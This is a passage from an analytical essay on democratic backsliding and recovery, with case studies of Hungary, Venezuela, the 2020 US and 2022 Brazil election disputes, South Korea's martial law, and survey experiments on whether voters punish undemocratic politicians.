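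PiS governed for half as long as Fidesz and never had the votes to change the constitution, and Scheppele considers the damage in Hungary deeper. Yet Hungary removed its president and changed its constitution within about ten weeks of Magyar taking office, while Poland's reforms stalled. The difficulty of reversal therefore depends on both the amount of damage and whether the winners have enough votes to get past the people the old government left in office. Carothers similarly says that Hungary combines an enormous amount of repair work with enormous power to do it.

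Speed has drawbacks, though. Szelényi describes three conflicting goals: reversing the damage quickly, preventing a populist comeback and respecting constitutional rules. Poland has given up much of the speed, but because its coalition has to bargain with a hostile president, it can't rewrite the constitution to suit itself. Hungary has moved quickly, and its critics think it has sacrificed some respect for the rules.

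### Venezuela and a supermajority that changed little

In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez began with less formal power than Orbán. He won the presidency in 1998, when his party and its allies had only about a third of the seats in congress. He went around congress by asking voters to approve an assembly that would write a new constitution. The existing constitution did not provide for such an assembly, but the Supreme Court allowed it. Chávez's supporters won a supermajority in the assembly, which took over lawmaking from the elected congress. New elections then gave his side a legislative majority.

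At first, the opposition competed in elections. After Chávez won again in 2000 and began to issue major laws by decree in 2001, parts of the opposition tried to remove him by other means, including a coup attempt in April 2002. In 2005 the main opposition parties boycotted the legislative election. Riedl and colleagues consider the boycott's effect devastating because it gave Chávez total control of the legislature and, through it, of courts and media where the opposition had retained influence.

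Voters could still stop Chávez for a time. In 2007 they rejected his proposal to let the president run for re-election indefinitely. He had left governors and mayors out of the proposal, so his own local leaders had little reason to bring out their supporters. In 2009 he included governors and mayors, and voters approved the new version.

In 2015 Venezuela's opposition united and won two-thirds of the seats in the National Assembly, close to the share that Tisza won in Hungary in 2026. In Hungary, such a majority chooses the prime minister and can rewrite the constitution. In Venezuela, Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, remained president, and a Supreme Court controlled by his allies annulled the Assembly's decisions. Unofficial results show that Maduro lost the 2024 presidential election by a wide margin, but he rejected them and stayed in office.

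Venezuela fits the prediction about form and function better than Hungary does. By 2024, Venezuelan elections still took place and revealed what voters wanted, but they no longer removed the government. In both countries the opposition won decisively on an uneven playing field. The countries differed in whether the people who controlled the courts, the election authorities and the armed forces would let the result take effect.

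### What decides whether a leader succeeds

Haggard and Kaufman identify three mechanisms in their sixteen cases: polarization, the leader's control of the legislature, and the gradual pace of abuses, which divides and disorients opponents. Control of the legislature fits these countries best. Fidesz had a supermajority from the start and made the most changes within three years. PiS had only an ordinary majority and achieved less. Chávez had no majority and first set out to get one.

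The gradual pace explains less about Hungary. Fidesz was openly writing a new constitution in 2011, and the opposition failed to stop it because it lacked the votes. Turkey is a better example of a disoriented opposition. Cleary and Öztürk's *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* describes a secret meeting in December 2003 at which Turkey's top generals worried that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan would dismantle the constitution but couldn't agree on a response. Twenty days later they invited him to a briefing and asked what he had meant by comparing democracy to a streetcar that you leave at your stop.

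Cleary and Öztürk compare five countries and argue that the opposition's choices matter as well as the leader's. In their terms, an opposition acts moderately when it tries to block a particular abuse or win the next election, and radically when it tries to remove the leader before the term ends by means other than an election, such as a coup, a boycott designed to cause a crisis, or a lawsuit to ban the ruling party.

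| Country | Opposition after the leader's second major election victory | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, 1999–2009 | Radical from 2002 | Leader established an autocracy |
| Turkey, 2002–2017 | Radical in 2008–2010 and 2015–2016 | Leader established an autocracy |
| Thailand, 2001–2006 | Radical in 2006 | Military removed the leader |
| Bolivia, 2006–2019 | Moderate until 2019, then radical | Leader left office in a crisis |
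| Ecuador, 2007–2017 | Moderate | Democracy survived |

A failed attempt to remove a leader gives the leader an excuse for further repression and makes the opposition look like the greater danger to democracy. A successful one can also end democracy, as in Thailand, because it overturns the result of an election. Moderation gives the opposition time, and a leader who looks unbeatable may be unpopular by the next election. But Cleary and Öztürk acknowledge that moderation is also risky, because small attacks can add up until the opposition has lost without a fight.

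Their table shows a strong pattern in only five countries, and the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. They expect an opposition to turn radical after heavy defeats, when the next election seems hopeless. If so, radical behaviour may partly be a sign that a leader is already close to total control. Chávez and Erdoğan might have ended democracy even against a patient opposition. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare leaders of similar strength who faced different kinds of opposition.

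Hungary, which was not among the five, supports part of the argument. The opposition relied on elections and lost three in a row to an entrenched government before it won. This strategy didn't prevent breakdown by V-Dem's standard, because the country became an electoral autocracy. But it preserved the opposition's chance to win through elections, and Orbán never had a failed coup to use as an excuse for taking that chance away.

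### Four routes and the checks they leave open

Riedl and colleagues add that the best form of resistance depends on how the leader gains power. They sort fifteen countries into four pathways:

| Pathway | How it works | Countries | Where resistance has a chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative capture | A disciplined majority passes laws that weaken other checks | Hungary, India, Moldova, Poland, Serbia, Turkey | Elections, local government, protest linked to elections |
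| Plebiscitary override | A popular leader without a majority uses referendums to bypass the legislature | Ecuador, Venezuela | Courts and election authorities, mainly at the start |
| Executive power grab | The leader acts alone, by decree or by closing other bodies | Brazil, Malawi, Tunisia | Courts, armed forces, a united opposition |
| Elite collusion | Rival elites share power among themselves at citizens' expense | Benin, Guatemala, Indonesia, Nicaragua | Mass mobilization, as in Guatemala |

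Legislative capture is the most common pathway in their sample and the closest to what the AI papers describe. Parliament keeps meeting and opposition members keep their seats, so people disagree about whether democracy is in danger and are slower to form coalitions. The leader's need for legitimacy hides the decline, but it can also provide a way out. A leader who claims to rule by the voters' mandate has to keep holding elections, which the opposition might win.

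The pathways partly overlap. Chávez turned to legislative capture once he had a majority, and in Tunisia, President Kais Saied followed an abrupt power grab with a referendum on a new constitution. A leader who meets resistance on one route may switch to another, which limits the classification's predictive value. The same leader may also use both gradual and sudden methods, which blurs the distinction between the two kinds of decline.

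Riedl and colleagues originally chose five countries that had at least partly recovered, five that had become weaker democracies, and five that had become authoritarian. Several of the weaker democracies later either recovered or got much worse. The two-state equation would predict this, but the evidence is modest because the group had only five members and the researchers had picked countries that were already changing.

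### Cases with known endings

A sample chosen by outcome, with equal numbers of recoveries and failures, can't show how often countries recover, because the researchers set the proportion in advance. It can also exaggerate the importance of anything the failures happen to share. For example, opposition parties may have boycotted elections in many countries that remained democracies, but few people write long case studies about those countries.

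A case's outcome can also change after researchers have classified it. Riedl and colleagues, writing before Orbán's government lost in April 2026, discuss Hungary among their severe cases and mention Magyar's party only for its partial success in the 2024 European elections. A historian would now describe the same events of 2010 to 2024 as part of the history of a government that eventually lost. Cleary and Öztürk end their study of Venezuela in 2009, six years before the opposition won its supermajority.

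Turning points have the same weakness. The 2005 boycott looks decisive because Chávez kept power afterwards. Before the 2026 election, someone could have cited good evidence that Hungarian democracy passed the point of no return in 2010, 2013 or 2018. The two-thirds rule is a more convincing threshold because everyone knew about it beforehand and could see what happened on each side of it.

Researchers can now record predictions about Hungary before the outcomes are known. If hysteresis is strong, they should expect Tisza to keep the electoral system that favors it, and a later government to be able to use the same supermajority powers to weaken the courts again. If hysteresis is weak, they should expect parliament to pass a more proportional electoral law by about the end of 2028, and the Constitutional Court to begin ruling against Magyar's government in cases that matter to it. If the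 government obeyed those rulings, that would be better evidence of recovery than replacing officials, however many it replaced.

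## The 2020 United States and 2022 Brazil elections as stress tests

Donald Trump in 2020 and Jair Bolsonaro in 2022 tried to stay in power after losing elections, whereas Viktor Orbán gave up office after losing his. Both attempts failed because particular people refused to help. Each lasted only weeks, so it is easier than in Hungary or Venezuela to work out who could have acted differently and how many refusals the outcome depended on. Both countries held national elections again in late 2026, which provide some evidence on whether surviving such an attempt shows that a democracy is sound or hides the damage.

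### Who stopped Trump in 2020

Americans choose their president through 538 electors. The states appoint them, almost always according to the popular vote in each state. Congress counts the electors' votes in January, and the vice president presides. In 2020 Joe Biden won 306 electors and Trump won 232. Biden led by about seven million votes nationally, but by only about 43,000 in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin combined. Without those three states he would have had no majority of electors.

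Trump and his allies filed about sixty lawsuits and lost nearly all of them. Nord and colleagues attribute the dismissals to a lack of evidence, though many cases also failed on procedural grounds, such as being filed too late. Several of the judges who ruled against Trump were his own appointees. The closest decision came in Wisconsin, where the state Supreme Court rejected his challenge four to three after Brian Hagedorn, a conservative judge, sided with three liberals. Even if Trump had won that case and taken Wisconsin's ten electors, Biden would still have won the election with 296.

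Outside the courts, Trump and his allies put pressure on officials, most of them Republicans:

| Who | What Trump or his allies wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Aaron Van Langevelde, member of Michigan's election board | Not to certify the result | He voted to certify, while the board's other Republican abstained |
| Brad Raffensperger, Georgia's secretary of state | To "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Biden's lead | He refused |
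| Rusty Bowers, speaker of Arizona's lower house | To help replace the state's electors | He refused |
| Senior Justice Department officials | To accept a new chief who would dispute the results | They threatened to resign together, and Trump dropped the plan |
| Mike Pence, vice president | To reject or delay electoral votes | He refused |

No state official could have changed the outcome alone. If Van Langevelde had abstained too, the board would have deadlocked, and a court would probably have ordered it to certify. Officials in at least three states would have had to give way, because Biden could have lost any two of Pennsylvania (20 electors), Georgia (16) and Michigan (16) and still had at least the 270 he needed.

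This redundancy made the system safer than if it had relied on any one official, but the protection can weaken quickly. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if three officials all give way, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. It then succeeds 0.8 per cent of the time. If the chance of refusing falls to 50 per cent, it succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time, about sixteen times as often. The risk rises steeply even though there is no threshold. Real officials also watch one another, as in the refusal cascades described earlier. The Justice Department officials agreed beforehand to resign together, so nobody had to go first.

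Pence was in a different position because he presided over the count for every state. The lawyer John Eastman proposed that he set aside the electors of seven states, which would have put Trump ahead by 232 to 222. Nobody knows what would have happened if Pence had agreed. Democrats controlled the House of Representatives and could have obstructed the session, the courts might have intervened, and Trump's term was due to end on 20 January in any case. Pence's refusal prevented a constitutional crisis, but Trump might have been denied a second term even without it.

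On 6 January 2021, thousands of Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol and stopped the count of electoral votes for several hours. Trump waited about two hours before telling them to go home. Congress resumed that evening and confirmed Biden's victory before dawn, but 139 House Republicans and eight senators voted to reject the electors of at least one state. An objection succeeds only with a majority in both chambers, so Republican senators, nearly all of whom voted no, were a more important obstacle than House Republicans.

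### Who stopped Bolsonaro in 2022

Bolsonaro began attacking Brazil's voting machines long before he lost the 2022 election. In August 2021 a constitutional amendment to add printed ballots won 229 votes in the lower house, 79 fewer than it needed. In July 2022 he told a gathering of foreign ambassadors that the electronic system was unreliable, without offering evidence of fraud.

Brazil's national electoral court both runs elections and judges disputes about them. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, presided over it in 2022. On the day of the runoff in October, highway police stopped buses, many of them in the north-east, where Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was strongest. Moraes ordered the police to end the operation. The court announced that evening that Lula had won by 50.9 per cent to Bolsonaro's 49.1 per cent. The speaker of the lower house, a Bolsonaro ally, accepted the result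 within hours.

In November Bolsonaro's party asked the court to throw out runoff votes from more than half of the machines. The same machines had recorded the first round, in which the party had won more seats in Congress than any other. Moraes told the party to include the first round in its complaint. When it didn't, he rejected the request and imposed a fine of 22.9 million reais.

Bolsonaro then turned to the armed forces. In December he and their commanders discussed a draft decree that would have used emergency powers to overturn the result. The heads of the army and air force later testified that they had refused to take part. The Supreme Court found that the head of the navy had offered his support. Bolsonaro denies planning a coup and says he only discussed options that the constitution allowed.

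Fewer people stood in Bolsonaro's way than in Trump's. In the United States, election officials in dozens of places could each have caused trouble, but none could have decided the outcome alone. In Brazil, one court controlled the count, and the army commander led by far the largest military force. If the army had agreed to act, the electoral court could not have resisted. Another general might still have disobeyed, but refusing the army's own commander would have been much harder than refusing a defeated president.

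On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters ransacked Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, and many called for the military to intervene. Lula took federal control of security in the capital, and the authorities cleared the protesters' camp outside army headquarters the next day. The transfer of power was already complete, so the rioters could succeed only if the armed forces joined them, and the forces' leaders had declined to help Bolsonaro while he was still president.

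### South Korea's six hours of martial law

South Korea had an even shorter crisis. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol attempted a self-coup by declaring martial law and banning political activity, including that of the National Assembly. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it. Soldiers entered the Assembly building but didn't force their way into the chamber, and 190 members reached it, some by climbing the fence. About two and a half hours after Yoon's announcement, all 190 voted to demand that he lift martial law, and he gave in before morning.

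The opposition had enough members present to win without the 18 from Yoon's own party. The impeachment vote was closer. It needed 200 votes, including at least eight from his party, and received 204 on the second attempt. The Constitutional Court unanimously confirmed his removal in April 2025. According to Nord and colleagues, South Korea featured as a declining country only a year ago and is now the closest of three countries to qualifying as a new case of democratization.

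Yoon failed, as Weingast's coordination argument would predict. Everyone could see that sending soldiers to parliament was a violation, the constitution specified the remedy, and the people who had to act knew where to go.

### Different consequences for the two leaders

In Brazil, judges decided whether Bolsonaro could return to office. In June 2023 the electoral court voted five to two to bar him from office for eight years because of his speech to the ambassadors. In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel voted four to one to convict him of attempting a coup, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. He began serving the sentence that November.

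In the United States, politicians were the first to decide whether to bar Trump from office. The House impeached him a week after the Capitol riot. A conviction would have let the Senate bar him from office by a simple majority, but only 57 of the 100 senators voted to convict, ten short of the required two-thirds. Colorado's highest court later removed him from the ballot under a constitutional ban on insurrectionists holding office, but the US Supreme Court ruled that states can't enforce that ban against candidates for federal office. Federal prosecutors indicted Trump in August 2023, then dropped the case after he won the 2024 election, because the Justice Department doesn't prosecute sitting presidents.

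In December 2022, Congress strengthened the rules for counting electoral votes, closing one of the routes Trump had tried. The law confirms that the vice president's role in the count is ceremonial, and an objection now needs the support of a fifth of each chamber instead of one member from each.

However, many of the people who had refused to help Trump later left office. Only two of the ten House Republicans who voted to impeach him were still in the House in 2023. Bowers lost a primary election, and Van Langevelde's party didn't nominate him for another term. Nord and colleagues report that 40 per cent of the country's election officials have left since 2020, although some would have left anyway. But in Georgia, a closely divided state, Raffensperger and Governor Brian Kemp, both Republicans who had refused to help overturn the result, won re-election in 2022.

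### The United States after Trump's return

V-Dem's index for the United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, a much larger decline than other ratings showed. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline “unprecedented”* reports that the country dropped from 20th to 51st in the world during 2025. The score for congressional limits on the president fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, a loss of 29 per cent that Nord and colleagues describe as a third. The score for judicial limits fell only from 0.90 to 0.84.

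The experts' rating of how likely Congress was to investigate wrongdoing by the executive fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4. In 2025 Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters, while Trump signed 225 executive orders. The administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved, and Trump dismissed the independent inspectors of at least 17 agencies. He also pardoned about 1,500 people convicted over the Capitol riot.

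Courts resisted more. Opponents filed over 600 lawsuits, and four federal judges blocked orders punishing law firms for representing Trump's opponents. According to Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down Trump's tariffs but suspended many lower-court rulings against the administration and stopped those courts from issuing nationwide injunctions. After losing the tariff case, Trump imposed a new 10 per cent global tariff under a different law.

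The administration and its defenders see these actions as restoring democratic control. In their view, the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so dismissing officials who resist an elected president's policies makes government more accountable to voters. When a single district judge blocks a national policy, they think the judge is the one overstepping, and they consider many of the Capitol prosecutions excessive. They see demands for voter lists and proof of citizenship as ordinary protections against illegal voting. They add that Congress hasn't lost any powers; Republicans won both chambers in 2024, and their members mostly agree with Trump.

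Parts of this defence are sound. Nord and colleagues call the theory of a unified executive "fringe", but the Supreme Court has accepted some of it, as when it ruled in 2020 that a president could dismiss the head of the consumer finance agency at will. Winning a case also shows that an action was lawful, though not that it left other checks intact, because executive aggrandizement is mostly legal by definition. The defence is weakest on spending, because Congress had already made those decisions by law and the president replaced them without a vote.

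The argument about Congress offers a different explanation for the fall in V-Dem's score. If Republicans chose not to investigate a president they supported, oversight could return as soon as the other party won a majority. The score would then reflect who controlled Congress more than any lasting damage to it. But oversight that works only under divided government is still a weak check, and many presidents begin their terms with a supportive majority in Congress.

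### When small legal steps come quickly

The American decline was fast for executive aggrandizement, which researchers usually think of as slow. Nord and colleagues calculate that a decline of the same size took Orbán more than four years, Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia eight, and the leaders of India and Turkey about a decade. Trump used similar methods, including dismissals, lawsuits and orders that claimed some legal basis, but only coups and a self-coup have produced larger one-year falls since 2000.

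The word "gradual" can describe both the size of each step and the time between steps. In the United States, executive orders came quickly, one every 39 hours on average, but few would have alarmed the public as much as soldiers in parliament. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that decline comes in small steps could therefore be right even about a decline that takes only a year.

Small steps and a slow pace help a leader in different ways. Small steps divide opponents because they are ambiguous, while a slow pace lets people get used to each loss before the next one. A leader who moves fast gives up the second advantage but can act before the courts respond, since an order can take effect in a day and a lawsuit may take months. Speed may also make a backlash more likely. Voters in 2026 could easily remember how Congress had behaved two years earlier, whereas the youngest Hungarian voters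 that year had been small children when Orbán took power.

The American episode starts in 2024, when the index fell by 0.04 and Biden was still president. Nord and colleagues link this decline partly to Trump's campaign threats against broadcasters and to the *Washington Post* owner's decision to stop the paper from endorsing Kamala Harris. Neither was an act of the government, so the initial decline fits poorly with a definition of backsliding as state-led.

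### The midterms of November 2026

V-Dem's election ratings for 2025 still reflected the 2024 vote, and there were reasons to worry about the next one. The Justice Department had sued 24 states that refused to hand over voter records, and the FBI had searched an election warehouse in Fulton County, Georgia. In *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized*, Fifield and Elkind (2026) describe the administration's threats to prosecute election officials, send agents to polling places and seize voting machines.

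Election Day on 3 November 2026 was mostly routine. Wang and Parks (2026) report in *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* that tens of millions of people voted without major disruption from federal interference. Republicans lost both chambers. By 8 November, CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026) estimated that Democrats would hold at least 54 Senate seats and around 256 of 435 House seats.

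Trump at first said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the midterm results, but four days after the election he was sharing posts that questioned them (Mollman, 2026, *Trump Shares Posts Questioning Midterm Election Results*). One called the Democratic vote for governor of Texas "Looney Tunes numbers". On 9 November he alleged fraud himself but gave no details (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Trump revives election fraud claims after crushing midterm defeat*). Not all Republicans followed him. In *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026), the news outlet News From The States describes a Republican county official in Arizona who told fellow Republicans the day after the election that denying results had to stop.

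*The Midterm Election Strengthened Democracy and Showed the Limits of Subversion Tactics* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, treats the result as a victory for democracy. That is reasonable, since voters removed the majority that had stopped restraining the president. But Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized*, asks whether the courts, the officials' preparations or the size of the defeat prevented a confrontation. By CBS's estimate, denying Democrats a House majority would have required overturning 39 races, whereas overturning three states would have been enough to change the presidential result in 2020. The midterms therefore provide little evidence about what would happen after a close election.

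They do test the defenders' argument about Congress. From January 2027, Democrats can use a simple majority to open investigations and refuse to approve spending, but they will be far short of the two-thirds they would need to override a veto or remove a president without Republican help. If oversight quickly returns to its earlier level, the decline of 2025 will look largely partisan and reversible. If the administration ignores subpoenas and spends as it likes, the change of majority will have restored Congress's check on the president formally but not in practice.

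### Brazil votes again

Brazil's 2026 election was closer, and the loser had a more specific complaint. Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, led Lula in the first round by about 47 per cent to 45. Lula won the runoff on 25 October by 51.79 per cent to 48.21, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Flávio said it was "impossible" to recognize the result and called for its annulment.

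Flávio Bolsonaro's complaint concerned the closing time of the polls. MercoPress' *A judge appointed by Jair Bolsonaro rejects his son’s case* (2026) reports that Cristiano Zanin, a Supreme Court justice and Lula's former lawyer, extended voting by two hours at 5.01 p.m., a minute after polls were due to close. Lula's coalition had requested the extension because some cities were short of buses. Bolsonaro's campaign had itself asked for longer hours in places hit by floods and power cuts. The order applied only to polling stations that were still open, and Bolsonaro called this unequal treatment of voters, according to Senado Notícias' *Flávio Bolsonaro contesta resultado da eleição e anuncia pedido de anulação* (2026). Público's *Flávio Bolsonaro rechaza los resultados electorales en Brasil* (2026) reports that electoral officials admitted "difficulties" and said no such extension had happened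 before.

A late change to the rules, ordered by a judge with that history, is a legitimate grievance but not good evidence that the wrong candidate won. Lula led by 4.4 million votes, about twice his margin in 2022, and Imirante's *Ministros do TSE avaliam que pedido de Flávio Bolsonaro para anular eleição* (2026) reports that members of the electoral court didn't expect the request to annul the election to succeed. The court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court, said the extension hadn't changed the result. The Rio Times' *Brazil Justice Rejects Election Fraud Claims* (2026) reports that another justice pointed to audits in every state and 179 observers from the Organization of American States. Most governments in the region, including several on the right, congratulated Lula, but Trump questioned the result.

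The courts' next move is harder to defend. The day after the vote, federal police stopped Senator Flávio Bolsonaro as he left his father's house and told him to hand over his passports, according to his account in *Flávio diz ter sido intimado pela PF a entregar passaportes* (Abrão and Rechmann, 2026). Moraes had ordered this, and *Fala de Flávio motivou Moraes a apreender passaporte* (Ramalho, 2026) reports that the order cited Flávio's speech against the result. Moraes called a ban on leaving the country appropriate to that stage of an existing investigation, according to *Moraes argumenta que proibição de Flávio deixar o país* (Terra, 2026). Jurists quoted in *Flávio Bolsonaro alvo de medidas judiciais* (Manfrin, 2026) called it political persecution.

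Both descriptions may be partly true. Brazil's judges have good reason to take such speeches seriously after 2022, when similar claims preceded an attempted coup. But an opposition leader with 48 per cent of the vote should be able to dispute an election through the courts without losing his passport for it. A few judges with wide powers stopped Bolsonaro in 2022, and it isn't obvious who would stop them if they misused those powers.

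### Resilience or hidden damage?

One reading is that institutions passed a severe test. Biden and Lula both took office, and V-Dem's index for Brazil has risen by 0.16 since 2022. The other reading, which resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, is that the attempts to overturn the results weakened the system in ways that appeared only later. On this view, the refusals of 2020 left the United States less able to resist democratic decline in 2025.

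American history partly supports the second reading. The index had partly recovered by 2023, so it gave little warning of what followed. During those years, Republicans who had opposed Trump were losing their seats or retiring. A yearly score for Congress could hardly reflect their loss, because the president was a Democrat and Republicans had strong reasons to investigate him. The effect became visible only when Republicans again controlled both Congress and the presidency.

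But hidden damage is easy to find after something has gone wrong. Trump returned because he won an election, and he would have lost if about 115,000 of his voters in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin had chosen Harris. Many who supported him cared mainly about prices or immigration. Had he lost, people would now describe the same primaries and retirements as temporary damage from a successful defence. The 2025 shock was also large, since a determined president had a loyal majority, so the steep fall doesn't show that a small push brought down a weakened system.

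Brazil kept the leader of its attempt to overturn the election off the ballot, and the United States didn't. That may explain why the steep decline came in the United States, but two cases can't settle this, and Brazil's ban didn't remove the movement behind its leader, which came within four points of winning under his son. I would give more weight to how democracy survived these elections than to the fact that it did. In 2020 its survival depended on officials in several states and a vice president, most of whom belonged to the losing candidate's party. Their refusal to overturn the result was evidence of resilience, but only for as long as people like them held those jobs.

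## Experiments on whether citizens notice and punish small violations

The officials who refused to overturn the 2020 election acted at the last moment. Voters can stop a politician much earlier, so a leader who dismantles checks step by step usually needs enough voters to let the early steps pass. They might do so because they don't recognize a violation, or because they care more about their party or its policies. Asking people whether they support democracy reveals little, since nearly everybody says yes. Even specific abuses attract few open supporters. According to The Conversation's *Why neutrality isn't neutral when it comes to democracy*, surveys of over 48,000 Americans between 2022 and 2025 found that only 8 per cent support making it harder for their political opponents to vote. Experiments can show what people do when defending democracy means giving up something else they want,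 such as a win for their party or a policy they favor.

### What a violation costs a candidate

In the best-known experiment, *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) showed 1,691 Americans sixteen pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature and asked them to choose one from each pair. Each candidate had a randomly chosen age, race, profession, party, and position on one economic and one social issue. In some pairs, one candidate had also taken an undemocratic position, such as saying that a governor from the same party should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges appointed by the other party. The rival's description included something harmless instead, such as serving on a committee that sets the legislature's schedule.

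Candidates with no undemocratic position won 50.0 per cent of the vote on average, and candidates with such a position won 38.3 per cent, a loss of 11.7 percentage points. But the experiment chose candidates' positions at random, which produced some odd candidates, including Republicans well to the left of their Democratic rivals. When Graham and Svolik kept only contests between a Democrat and a Republican in which the Democrat's policies were to the left of the Republican's, the loss fell to 3.5 points.

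The vast majority of the same respondents had correctly rated these positions as undemocratic one to three weeks earlier, so ignorance doesn't explain this leniency. Party loyalty explains more of it. In contests between the parties, 63.1 per cent of respondents chose their own party's candidate when neither candidate had violated a democratic principle, and 54.8 per cent still did when their own candidate had, so only about one in eight of a party's usual supporters abandoned it. The type of violation mattered less. Candidates who wanted to prosecute journalists lost 16.1 points and those who wanted to ban protests lost 10.2. Candidates lost more support for a tax conviction or several extramarital affairs than for undermining democracy.

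Graham and Svolik's model shows how this can happen among people who sincerely value democracy. A voter at position x on a policy scale suffers a loss of α(x − p)² from a candidate at position p, plus a fixed loss δ if the candidate violates a democratic principle. Suppose that α is 8, δ is 2, and the candidates stand at −0.2 and 0.2. Voters to the right of zero normally prefer the right-wing candidate, but if that candidate commits a violation, everyone between 0 and 0.31 switches. If the candidates move apart to −0.4 and 0.4, only voters between 0 and 0.16 switch. The voters value democracy as much as before, but switching now brings them a larger policy loss. The range of voters who punish a violation shrinks smoothly as the candidates move apart, with no tipping point.

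A real election gave a similar result. On the eve of a 2017 congressional election in Montana, Republican candidate Greg Gianforte assaulted a journalist. Nearly all absentee voters had already returned their ballots, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with people who voted the next day. Across 87 precincts, the assault reduced Gianforte's share of the election-day vote by about 3.6 percentage points, and the loss was smaller where Republicans were stronger. He won with about 53 per cent of the two-party vote. Absentee ballots made up 73 per cent of the total, and if those voters had reacted the same way, he would still have won with roughly 50.6 per cent. However, an assault is conspicuous, so this case tests whether voters punish a violation, not whether they notice a less visible one.

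### Later experiments and other countries

Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, reviews later experiments on whether voters punish undemocratic candidates. Several found considerable willingness to do so, and several found little. Part of the disagreement may come from not separating whether voters recognize undemocratic behaviour from whether they punish it. Yeung cites a 2024 study by Kristian Frederiksen which found that people can still recognize such behaviour by politicians they agree with, but that this often isn't enough to change their vote.

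*Citizens as a democratic safeguard?* (Jacob, 2024) reports a Polish experiment in which respondents chose between candidates from the country's two main political camps and then learned whether their choice had won. Some also learned that their winning candidate had refused to appoint members of another party to the electoral commission, and others that their losing candidate had refused to concede. Here too, respondents generally disapproved, but few, if any, withdrew their support at the next election. Better-informed and more liberal voters were more critical, but they wouldn't necessarily remove the politician either.

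Frederiksen's *When democratic experience distorts democracy* uses data from 43 countries and finds that citizens of young democracies punish governments for violating democratic principles, while citizens of old ones don't. This fits the formal model in which small steps are safest for a would-be autocrat where few people suspect their leaders. But old and young democracies also differ in wealth and party systems, so the comparison can't show that trust in leaders is the reason.

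People may also tolerate violations because they fear the other side. *The Subversion Dilemma* found that the American partisans who most feared that their opponents would subvert democracy were also the most willing to subvert it themselves. In two experiments with 2,543 and 1,848 people, correcting these often exaggerated fears made partisans more committed to democratic norms. Their commitment rose as soon as the fears weakened, so it showed no hysteresis, although a survey can't show whether the improvement lasts through the next hostile campaign.

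### Do people recognize an early step?

In most of these experiments, respondents judge a violation whose harm is fairly plain. Clayton (2022), in *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, instead studied steps that do little damage themselves but make a later power grab possible. One group of Americans read about a state law that lets the legislature review the ballot count and accept or reject election results. A second group also read that the ruling party later lost an election, alleged fraud on very little evidence and used the law to reject the result. A control group read about an action that didn't threaten democracy.

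The share of respondents who saw a threat to democracy was 43.8 per cent for the harmless action, 64.8 per cent for the law alone and 75.1 per cent for the full sequence. Clayton concludes that citizens are poor at anticipating power grabs. The results also support a more favourable reading, because the law alone produced about two-thirds of the total increase, before anyone had abused it.

Real laws are harder to judge than this one, which Clayton described in two plain sentences. In a second experiment, alarm fell further when politicians defended the law as good for democracy. Willingness to support the law, or even the power grab, was also 25 to 28 points higher among Democrats and 44 to 45 points higher among Republicans when their own party was responsible. Early steps are therefore somewhat hard to recognize as threats, but the bigger obstacle seems to be that many people who might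 object belong to the party that benefits.

### Does the order of small steps matter?

*Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo and Prato, 2021) explains why a leader who plans several violations could benefit from starting with a severe one, even though starting with mild ones might arouse less suspicion. In this theory, voters judge a leader against what they have come to expect, which is called their reference point. Suppose they expect 2 units of damage to democracy, and an early challenge to its norms makes them expect 8. If the leader then does 4, voters feel relieved, even though the damage is twice what they originally expected. The theory requires voters to be unsure what the leader wants. It also implies that greater polarization should lead to fewer mild violations but more severe ones.

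Yeung's experiment tested the two strategies. In January 2024, 4,234 Americans read about an invented governor who shared their party and their policy views. The governor took six actions, three months apart, and after each one Yeung asked respondents whether they would vote to recall the governor. Three groups read about the same six violations, ordered from mildest to most severe, from most severe to mildest, or mixed. The mildest was barring election officials from accepting money from non-partisan organizations, and the most severe was proposing to abolish a bipartisan election commission. A fourth group read about six controversial but democratic actions, such as vetoing a bill.

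Starting with the worst violation was the riskiest order for the governor. After two violations, about 68 per cent of the group that saw the worst first had voted for recall at least once, compared with 46 per cent of the group that saw the mildest first. A governor who starts with a severe violation may never benefit from voters' lower expectations, because so many of them have already turned against the governor. The mixed order worked about as well for the governor as the mildest-first order, so a leader may not need to plan the order carefully as long as the worst violation doesn't come first.

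By the sixth violation the order no longer mattered, and 18 or 19 per cent of respondents in each of the three groups had never voted for recall. Small steps delayed the reaction but did not prevent it. A delay still helps a leader who can use the time to weaken elections, but the experiment did not test this because the recall vote stayed fair throughout. The experiment is also not a full test of Grillo and Prato's theory, because respondents knew the governor's party and policies from the start, which removed some of the uncertainty the theory requires.

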